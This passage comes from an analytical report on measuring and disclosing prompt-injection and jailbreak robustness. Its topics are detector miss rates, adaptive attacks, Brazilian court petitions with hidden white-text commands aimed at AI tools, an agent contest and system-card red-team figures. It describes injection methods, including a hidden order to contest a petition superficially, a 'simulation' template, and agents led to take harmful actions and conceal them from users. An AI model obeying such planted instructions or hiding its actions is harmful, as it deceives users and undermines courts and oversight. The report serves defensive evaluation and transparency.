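| Detector | Jailbreaks | Harmful instructions inside a document | Instructions inside a document that change the model's task |
|---|---|---|---|
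| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 8.1% | 46.7% | 80.5% |

On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed at least a 99% probability of being harmless. That average was about the same whether a detector missed one attack in a hundred or nearly all of them.

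A deployer with limited staff might ask reviewers to check only borderline scores. They would find few of the missed attacks that way, because the detector scores those attacks among the safest texts. To estimate how many it missed, they would have to read a random sample of everything the detector passed. GDS received 26,508 questions, so if each of the 508 attempts was a single question, about 26,000 questions remain. If GDS had read a random 1,000 of those and found no jailbreak attempts, then by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 78 among the 26,000.

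Biswas also checked whether the missed attacks worked, by running the injections against two small Qwen models with no other defence. About 41% succeeded against one model and 43% against the other. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 let through between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 let through 97% or more. Attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so a deployer cannot assume the missed ones were weak.

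These results probably overstate the problem for GOV.UK Chat's pilots. Biswas did not test JailbreakChecker, and the two target models were much weaker than the ones GDS used. All 508 recorded attempts were also jailbreaks, which the detectors caught far more reliably than instructions inside documents. At the miss rates Biswas measured for jailbreaks, 508 recorded attempts would imply between 5 and 80 unrecorded ones. The risk is greater for a service that reads letters, court filings or tenders, because its detector might miss most of the injections and its records would then show little sign of them.

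False alarms, by contrast, inflate the count of attempts. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. If half of GDS's 508 attempts were innocent questions, only 254 would be real, and the upper bound on the success rate would double to about 1.2%.

### Attackers who adapt

Even a complete and accurate count of attacks reflects only the efforts of the people who made them. Most users of the GOV.UK Chat pilots had little reason to try hard, so the pilots' results may not hold against determined attackers. Contests such as Freysa and HackMyClaw, which invite outsiders to manipulate an AI agent for a prize, attract people with more reason to persist.

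In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, while others trained the model on known attacks, screened text with a separate detector, or checked for manipulation with a secret that the attacker was not supposed to know.

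The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated methods not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, some of them programs and some people, that proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, allowed plenty of computing power, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

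Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that relied on extra instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One of the detectors was ProtectAI-v2, which suggests that the misses Biswas found without adapting the attacks are closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

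The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and together defeated all 40 challenges. On a selected set of challenges where the researchers could compare the participants with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants as a group succeeded every time. A single participant would have done worse than the group, but a public service also faces a group, whose members can share what works.

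A low success rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence because weak defences can produce it too. A public count of failed attempts has the same weakness if most were copies of well-known tricks. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that a test is informative only if the testers tried hard to break the defence.

There are reasons not to apply the 90% figure directly to a deployed service. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. Some of their attackers could see a detector's confidence score or knew exactly how the defence worked. One defence failed 76% of the time when the attacker lacked such knowledge and 95% when the attacker had it. They also tested each defence mostly on its own, whereas a deployer can combine several,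 limit the number of attempts and ban users. Their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, though they said detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Anthropic cited the study in the Opus 4.6 system card when it warned that tests with fixed attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own results depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. In the graphical-interface test, Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts. A stronger version of Shade, which Anthropic obtained later, succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time with one attempt and reached 78.6% of its goals within 200. Anthropic noted that success rates would probably be lower in real use, because the test scenarios were simple and the model always came across the planted instructions.

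Later models have also withstood some adaptive attacks. In Anthropic's browser test, an adaptive attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Without added safeguards, it succeeded at least once in 18.8% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in 2.1% against Opus 4.6. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against the best current systems. The researchers' objection to relying on a weak attacker still applies, as Anthropic's experience with the two versions of Shade illustrates.

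### What 508 failures establish

If GDS judged the outcomes separately from the guardrail and missed few attempts, its count shows that ordinary users who tried to jailbreak the pilots succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, which rules out a badly defended chatbot. That is useful to know about a service whose users are mostly like the pilots' and whose failures are mostly embarrassing.

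The count supports less confidence about the current version, which is built on Claude. If the attempts were spread evenly over the questions, 51 of them took place in the app pilot, and those 51 failures give an upper bound of 5.7% for this version. The lower figure of 0.59% also counts the web pilot's attempts, so it applies only if the change of model made no difference.

A run of 508 failed attacks is also a weak basis for predicting that the next 508 will all fail. Someone who treated every success rate as equally likely before seeing those failures should now give only about even odds of another perfect run. A reader with good independent evidence that the system is strong could reasonably be more optimistic.

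GDS could use the count as a baseline for the public service. It should expect about three successes in every 508 attempts (0.59%). A dozen in the same number of attempts would be strong evidence that the attackers had improved, that a change had weakened the system, or that GDS had started to notice successes it used to miss.

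## What can disclosed incidents show?

GDS reduced 508 attacks to a single total. A deployer can instead describe particular attacks by saying what the attacker wrote, how far the attack got and who noticed it. Outsiders can check such an account more easily than a total, but the attacks a deployer chooses to describe are rarely typical of those it received.

### Caught, found later or never noticed

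A deployer may catch an attempt before it has any effect, or learn days or months later that an attack succeeded. Some attacks go unnoticed, so they cannot appear in any disclosure.

A deployer that discloses only the attempts it caught will look good whether its safeguards stop 99% of attacks or 10%. Such accounts, like a bare total of blocked attempts, should barely change a reader's opinion of the safeguards, especially since the attempts it caught were probably the cruder ones.

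A deployer's report that an attack succeeded is more credible than a report that one failed, partly because it is embarrassing. It also suggests that the deployer can find attacks that get past its defences, since a deployer that relied only on its filter's alerts would miss them. Readers then have more reason to believe the rest of the deployer's record, including any periods with no reported successful attacks. However, the successful attack is also slight evidence that the system is less secure.

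In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken its coding tool, Claude Code, by splitting an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm. The group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Although the disclosure reflected badly on Claude's safeguards, it was good evidence that Anthropic searches for misuse they miss.

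An admission is weaker evidence of openness when the deployer has no choice but to make it. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD disabled part of its British chatbot after a customer got it to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. The customer had already posted the exchange online, so the public can infer little from DPD's acknowledgement of an error about how hard the company looks for failures. A deployer might also admit to a trivial failure so that people assume it has no serious ones to report.

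### The petition in Parauapebas

The best-documented attempt to manipulate a public body's AI that was caught comes from Brazil. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, ruled on an ordinary employment claim for R$842,500. The claimant's two lawyers had hidden a sentence in the petition in white type on a white background.

*Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin's article for the Mato Grosso bar association, reproduces the sentence and parts of the ruling. The sentence was in capitals, with "attention" misspelt. It was an instruction for any artificial intelligence to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever command it received.

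The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, and reported them to the bar and to the regional court's disciplinary office. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* put the fine at $16,000. The law allowed up to 20%. According to Sagin, the judge took into account that the hidden text had done no concrete harm. The defendant had never responded to the claim, so nobody had used an AI tool to write a defence. But the judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the petition, whether or not the hidden text worked.

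Galileu, the tool involved, is a generative AI system that the labour court of Rio Grande do Sul developed and the labour courts' national council later adopted nationwide. Accounts of its role differ. Sagin credits the judge with noticing something odd in the document and doubts that Brazilian courts generally have automatic filters for hidden text. The ruling gives Galileu a larger role, placing the discovery at the point when the tool processed the petition, according to a paper by Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino in *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), a volume of CONPEDI conference papers.

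The regional labour court gave the fullest version. It appears in *Nota Técnica* (2026), a decision by the National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts. In that version, Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text, and the judge then checked it. The accounts are compatible if the software raised the alert and the judge exposed the words by changing their colour. The difference matters because, if the judge alone found the text, the incident would be no evidence that Galileu can detect an injection.

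### What would Galileu have produced?

If Galileu blocked the text, the instruction never tested the model behind it. The case is then evidence that the filter caught one crude injection, but not that the model would have resisted it.

The order to contest the petition superficially was also best suited to a different target, the AI tool of the defendant's lawyer, because in Brazilian procedure the defendant contests a petition. The judge thought the claimant's lawyers were aiming at any tool the other side might use and, in theory, at the court's own. A tool asked to summarise the petition might have ignored the order because it had no defence to write, or it might have written a summary that accepted the claimant's documents without question.

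The court could find out by switching off the filter on a copy of Galileu and running the petition through it with and without the hidden sentence. It would have to run each version many times, since the output varies. Reviewers who did not know which version had produced each output could then compare the results. If the hidden sentence made no difference, the model had probably resisted it and the filter was a second layer of protection. If it did make a difference, the court would learn how much the protection depends on the filter.

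No Brazilian court appears to have published such a comparison for this petition or a later one. The judge in Parauapebas did not legally need one, because the lawyers were liable whatever the tool would have done.

Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino think undetected injections are the graver problem. In their CONPEDI paper, they argue that a successful injection proves that a court accepted the tool's output uncritically, in breach of the human supervision that the CNJ's 2025 rules on AI require. This is a little too strong, because even a judge who studies a summary closely can't tell that it omits an argument without checking the petition. But the argument does identify an awkward incentive, since a court that finds a successful injection also uncovers evidence against itself.

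### The cases that followed

Other courts soon found hidden text too. In June 2026 a judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) described cases in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba under a headline that quoted someone calling them only the tip of the iceberg. That may well be right, but nobody can tell from the detected cases alone how many others there are.

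Brazil's Supreme Court first detected an attempt to manipulate its AI system in September, in an appeal from Minas Gerais over a public job. The court's technology department alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin (Macia, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, 2026). It had found the attempt with a tool it built to detect malicious interference (Agência Brasil, *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF*, 2026). The lawyer admitted the attempt and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his argument. Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242.

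Zanin also said that he does not use AI in his analyses. If no AI tool read the petition for him, the injection could not have influenced his vote. The case is good evidence that the court can find hidden text, but no evidence that a model would resist the injection.

The text was also subtler than the sentence in Parauapebas. Macia's newspaper found two identical hidden passages, which set out the lawyer's arguments over more than 400 words and suggested the outcome. A filter that looks for commands to an AI might miss such a passage, but one that compares the colour of the letters with the background should catch both. Neither filter would reliably catch manipulation written in ordinary black type.

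More fines followed. On 1 October, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reported that Moraes had fined a lawyer defending a man accused over the January 2023 attacks on Brazil's government buildings. In November, *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (RedeTV!, 2026) reported that the Supreme Court had fined a lawyer for an instruction written in small letters. By then, according to *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* (Sofia, 2026), an American court had cited the Parauapebas ruling.

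The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, announced soon after the Parauapebas ruling that it had found injections in its existing caseload and would map them, as the CNJ noted. It has since released a count of at least 40 filings with hidden commands found by November, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026). Luis Felipe Salomão, one of its justices, said all the systems the court uses day to day have barriers against such fraud.

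The 40 filings show that attempts are more than isolated cases. Readers would need to know how many filings the court searched, and how, to calculate a rate. The court receives several hundred thousand cases a year, so the 40 might be nearly all the injections or a small part of them.

A search of existing cases can also uncover attacks that succeeded. Some of the 40 filings may have passed through the court's AI tools before anyone looked for hidden text. The court could support Salomão's statement by disclosing how many did, what the tools produced, and whether the barriers were in place at the time.

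### What the National Justice Council recommends

On 9 June 2026 the CNJ unanimously approved *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), a technical note on prompt injection for the courts it oversees. The note makes recommendations and leaves sanctions to judges.

The CNJ distinguishes leaks from manipulated behaviour. Software can check an answer for passwords, confidential identifiers or parts of the system prompt, because the deployer can define these in advance. The same check is much weaker against an instruction to favour one side. The CNJ warns that a summary "may seem formally impartial" and still be contaminated. Human review alone does not solve this. The CNJ expects review to become a formality in busy courts if reviewers don't have logs, sources and marked suspicious passages.

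The CNJ therefore recommends that protection start before a model reads the document. Software should keep details such as the size and colour of the type, its contrast with the background and its position on the page. It should then separate the text a person would ordinarily see from anything suspicious, and give the model the visible text. The rest may be evidence, so the CNJ recommends preserving the suspicious passage, its location and the technical reason for removing it.

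Some existing practices make this harder. According to Sagin, the courts of Rondônia issued their own note on manipulation in 2025, before the Parauapebas case. The note recommended logs, security tests, human review and converting documents to plain text. Conversion makes white letters visible to a human reader but erases the evidence that they were white, so a court needs to keep the original file. Codex, a national archive that held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text by 2023, has the same problem. Sagin expects auditors to find hidden text there easily. They could search for sentences addressed to an AI, but they would need the original files to prove that anyone had hidden them.

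Proof of concealment also matters for punishment. The Minas Gerais courts distinguish lawyers who carelessly file material that an AI invented from those who hide commands. CIJMG (2026), a note from the courts' intelligence centre, treats hiding commands as deliberate procedural fraud.

The CNJ wants the court to note in the case file any injection that a system detects, so that the parties and the judge know about it. The entry could identify the document, the type of hidden content, what the AI system did with it, the time, and the versions of the model and its instructions.

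For incidents, the council recommends a fuller log that also records the settings, the input and output, the user who made the request, the filters that activated, the alerts and the measures taken. The council points out that a court can use this evidence to process the document again under controlled conditions. A court that kept such a log could therefore run the comparison that is missing in the Parauapebas case.

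In the note, the CNJ also proposes that Sinapses, its national register of the courts' AI systems, hold a history of each system's adversarial tests. The tests should cover the software that extracts text from documents, using cases such as invisible layers, tiny type and hostile metadata. The council warns that very brief tests can create a false sense of security and asks for varied, adaptive tests repeated at intervals. It classes logs as an initial measure but red-teaming and adaptive tests as advanced ones, so a court could follow the note for some time before it had any test results to enter in the register.

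The note ends with 18 proposals, but none is for courts to publish totals or test results, which is the main gap for the public. A citizen may be able to read about one injection in a case file, but cannot tell from it how often a court's tool catches or misses injections.

### What must deployers report?

Few laws specifically require anyone to report manipulation attempts. Reporting laws mostly apply once serious harm has occurred, and often to developers instead of deployers.

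Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they occurred. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for the most serious disruptions. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority.

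The Act's high-risk category includes AI that helps judges research the facts or the law or apply the law to a case. A tool like Galileu could therefore fall under Article 73 if a European court used it, but a chatbot that only explains public guidance generally would not. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect as of December 2026.

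Even then, a court that blocked an injection would have nothing to report under Article 73. The court would have to report a successful injection only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as a breach of a litigant's right to a fair hearing. Someone would first have to notice the injection and connect it to the harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A manipulated court summary is far less serious, so the law would not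 require a developer to report it.

| Rule | Must someone report a failed attempt? | Must someone report a successful injection? | Who receives the report? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Only if it leads to a listed serious harm | National supervisory authority | The article does not require publication |
| California SB 53 | No | Only if it leads to a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
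| CNJ note (recommendation) | Yes, if the system detects it | Yes, if someone detects it | The judge and parties, and the judiciary's cyber-incident centre where its rules apply | Entries in case files that are open to the public |

Other laws require public bodies to report some incidents. In Britain, for example, a body whose manipulated chatbot disclosed personal data would normally have to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. An offensive reply or wrong advice about a benefit would not by itself trigger that duty. The British transparency standard that covers GOV.UK Chat does not require bodies to report either.

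### What do incident databases add?

Because official reports are mostly confidential, outsiders depend heavily on public databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news reports about AI. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it could plausibly have done so. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors group reports about the same event and include near misses as well as events that caused harm.

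Deployers do not control what these databases record. A customer, journalist or researcher can make a successful attack public, and a single entry may refute a deployer's claim that no attack has succeeded. Readers can also look up how attackers manipulated similar systems elsewhere.

Finding no entry for a system in an incident database is much less informative than finding one. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of weak systems and 1% of strong ones would appear in the database within a year. Finding an entry would multiply the odds that a system is weak by five. Finding none would multiply the odds that it is strong by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Tools used inside courts and ministries are especially likely to be missing, since outsiders rarely see their output. The Parauapebas case became news because a judge described it in a ruling. Reporters would have had nothing to cover if an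 injection had altered a summary without anyone noticing.

### Why deployers under-report

Economists have studied why organisations withhold bad news. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that when buyers know a seller can prove a product's quality, they assume the worst if the seller says nothing, so sellers with reasonably good products disclose. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the pressure to disclose weakens when outsiders are unsure whether the organisation has anything to disclose.

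Deployers of AI are usually in the situation Dye describes. When a deployer discloses no successful attacks, the public cannot tell whether it found none, found some and hid them, or never looked. A deployer that never looks also saves money and avoids legal duties, because the deadlines in Article 73 and SB 53 start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or discovers it.

A court that searches old cases for successful injections may have to reopen some, which gives it another reason not to look. Sagin notes that if someone proved that manipulation had contaminated a decision, the parties could argue about whether the decision was void. Announcing that it caught a lawyer attempting an injection doesn't expose the court to this risk, and may deter others.

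Stricter reporting rules could produce paperwork instead of information. The CNJ feared that courts would respond with mere formalities if they had to adopt all its recommendations at once. A confidential reporting scheme could partly solve this by protecting AI deployers who report a successful attack early, while still allowing penalties for hiding one. American aviation has a similar scheme. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An independent body could also run the same retrospective search at every court, so that no court looked worse merely because it searched harder.

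### What a useful disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure covers all the attacks a deployer found in a stated period and explains how the deployer looked for them. Most of the fields below need only a number or a sentence.

| Field | What it should state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The versions of the model, instructions and guardrails, with dates of changes | An attack on an old version may say little about the current one |
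| Exposure | The period covered and the number of questions or documents processed | Forty injections mean different things in 4,000 filings and in four million |
| Definitions | What counted as an attempt and a success, and who judged them | A deployer can lower its success rate by defining success narrowly |
| Route | Whether users typed the attack or hid it in material the system read | Resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence of resistance to prompt injection |
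| Discovery | How many attacks the guardrails, staff, random checks and outsiders each found | Attacks found without the guardrails are evidence of what the guardrails miss |
| Outcome | How many attacks the deployer blocked, how many reached the model without effect, how many changed an output or a decision, and how many it could not classify | A single "prevented" total hides these differences |
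| Delay | The dates of the attack and of its discovery | A long delay suggests that other successes may still be undiscovered |
| Replay | What the system produced with and without the malicious text | Readers learn whether the model resisted or depended on a filter |
| Consequences | Who suffered harm, whether the deployer told them, and what it corrected | People may need to challenge a decision |
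| Repair | What the deployer changed and whether the same attack and variants of it still work | Blocking one exact sentence is not a general fix |
| Omissions | What the deployer withheld, why, and which independent reviewers saw it | Readers can judge whether secrecy covers a detail or the main result |

The discovery field is particularly useful for judging a filter. Suppose a court reported that its filter found 40 injections, and that staff found none when they checked a random sample of 2,000 filings the filter had passed. Readers would then have some reason to trust the filter. Without that check, they would know that the 40 came from the filter alone.

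A deployer could restrict an attack's exact wording and the filter's settings to vetted reviewers and publish the rest. A Brazilian court that kept the logs the CNJ recommends would already have most of what it needs, but it would still have to sample the documents its filter passed and replay the injections the filter caught.

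## What makes a published red-team result convincing?

A red team attacks at an agreed time, so the deployer can record every attempt and check every result, whereas a deployer that relies on incidents for evidence has to wait for an attack and then notice it. But the deployer also chooses who attacks and for how long, so a deployer with a weak system can commission a test that the system is sure to pass. Readers cannot rerun the test, so they have to judge it by what the publisher discloses, and eight facts matter most.

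| What the publisher should state | How leaving it out can make a weak system look strong |
|---|---|
| Who attacked, and who paid them | The testers may have lacked skill, or hoped that a kind verdict would bring more work |
| What access they had | Testers who can only type into a chat window cannot find flaws in the way the system reads documents |
| How long they tried | A team that stops after a day will miss an attack that takes a week to develop |
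| Whether they adapted their attacks | Old attacks often fail against a model whose developer trained it on them |
| What counted as an attempt and a success | A strict definition of success, or a loose definition of an attempt, lowers the rate |
| Who or what judged the outcomes | A judge that overlooks half the successes halves the rate |
| Which version they attacked, with which settings and safeguards | The public may be using a weaker configuration |
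| What the publisher left out | The published test may be the best of several |

### A competition against 13 models

In late 2025, Gray Swan, the company that makes the automated attacker Shade, invited the public to manipulate AI agents, which are models that can operate other software. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest in enough detail to answer most of the questions in the table. Gray Swan ran the contest with AISI, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

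Participants chose from 41 scenarios in which an agent was partway through a task. In one, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker could write the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tried to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

All 13 models were vulnerable. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus in 13 of them.

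Some sponsors had an interest in the result, since the contest tested their own models and several of their employees co-wrote the paper. To guard against favouritism, Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants and shuffled the models' order. It also gave the full data to AISI and CAISI, which allowed them to check the published figures.

The rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculated their rates from all attempts, which counts the three-quarters that nobody submitted as failures. Most of those probably did fail, because participants wanted the prizes and so had reason to submit any attack that seemed to work.

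Success rates with different denominators can easily mislead readers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, with over 62,000 successes. That is 3.4% of attempts, but the published overall success rate is 12.7%, which must use a smaller denominator. Comparing 12.7% with the later contest's 3.2% would suggest that models had become four times as robust, when the rates on the same basis are 3.4% and 3.2%. As in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks in the earlier contest succeeded more often when hidden in material the agent read (27.1%) than when typed directly (5.7%).

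The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. In most of the later contest's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. Concealed attacks are more dangerous, but a payment to the wrong account does damage even if the agent mentions it.

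Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the prize money came to about 15 cents per attempt, and a company bidding for a public contract would have far more to gain from one success.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios with only small changes. A deployer can therefore report an attack success rate near zero by testing a strong model with attacks collected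 from weak ones, so readers should ask where the attacks came from.

Attacks that had beaten a model also failed fairly often when the researchers reran them on the same model, so one failed rerun does not prove that a deployer has fixed the flaw. The contest's figures are also becoming dated, since Gray Swan held further rounds until August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

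### What government testers found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates software for its user, in July 2025. CAISI had used early access to study how the product worked. It found two new security vulnerabilities and at first thought other protections made them impossible to exploit. After further analysis, it combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

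If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it could honestly have reported two minor flaws and no way to exploit them. Readers therefore need to know how long testers worked and what they had not yet tried.

OpenAI did not state how many runs the 50% success rate was based on. Five successes in ten runs would fit a true rate from about 19% to 81%, and fifty in a hundred would fit one from about 40% to 60%. The difference hardly matters for an attack this serious. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which is good evidence that it responds quickly, but it did not say whether CAISI attacked the repaired version.

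From May to August 2025, AISI tried to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and found the safeguards much stronger by the end.

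If testers with inside help fail to manipulate a system, outsiders will probably fail too. If the testers succeed, an outsider might still fail, and OpenAI stressed that real attackers would lack the testers' advantages.

Anthropic gave the US and UK governments similar access. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the governments found several prompt injections that worked on Claude and a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round the safeguards for many different requests. The jailbreak was so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching it.

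AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that they found one in every system they tested, but that the time needed rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Hours are easier than percentages to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. Several hours of expert work would deter most people who want a rude poem from a government chatbot, but probably not a lawyer with a claim for R$842,500, the amount at stake in Parauapebas. The measure depends on the testers' skill, though, and it covers only the first discovery, since other attackers can copy a jailbreak in seconds once someone publishes it.

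### Seven results for one model

Developers publish most of their red-team results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported several prompt injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1. Some of these tests included probes, guardrails that scan incoming material for hidden instructions.

| Setting | Attacks | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
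|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | Fixed set of 1,804 from public contests | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding | Older version of Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, with probes | Stronger version of Shade | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | Shade | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
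| Browser, with probes and a check on actions | Same attacks | 0% | 0 of 110 |

A company that uses Fable 5.1 could truthfully quote 0% or 57%. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both figures. It warned that the stronger version of Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage real attackers would rarely have.

Results reported under the name Fable 5.1 are misleading because they partly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a guardrail passes requests resembling cyberattacks. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack, while none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The guardrail had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those, so this result does not show that it is almost immune.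 A deployer also needs to count the requests that Opus 4.8 answers, because its users get whichever model responds.

Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the graphical interface succeeded 0.18% of the time with extended thinking and 3.57% without it, about twenty times as often. This comparison was wrong in earlier system cards for the Claude 5 models. Gray Swan found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. Any deployer that relied on those figures and turned thinking off to save money had less protection than it believed.

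The attacks also go out of date. In July, Anthropic reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5, with 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed set. By September, the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results, which probably explains most of the increase.

OpenAI's summaries are sometimes harder to use. For example, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That ranks the two models, but a deployer deciding whether to let an agent read strangers' emails needs to know how often attacks succeed on that kind of task.

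These results also apply to models that their developers have already replaced. Anthropic announced a cheaper successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

SecureBio's outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how to report versions properly. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers requests for help with biological misuse, including ways to evade screening. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. It tested versions with all the production safeguards and versions without some of them. With the production safeguards on, the model refused every screening-evasion request. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused these requests, so the model itself provided almost no protection on that task. Testing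 only the complete system would have missed this. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. That is encouraging, but new requests would better test whether the fix was general.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Red teams make so many attempts that software usually judges the outcomes. Let *p* be the true attack success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The reported rate is then

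*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

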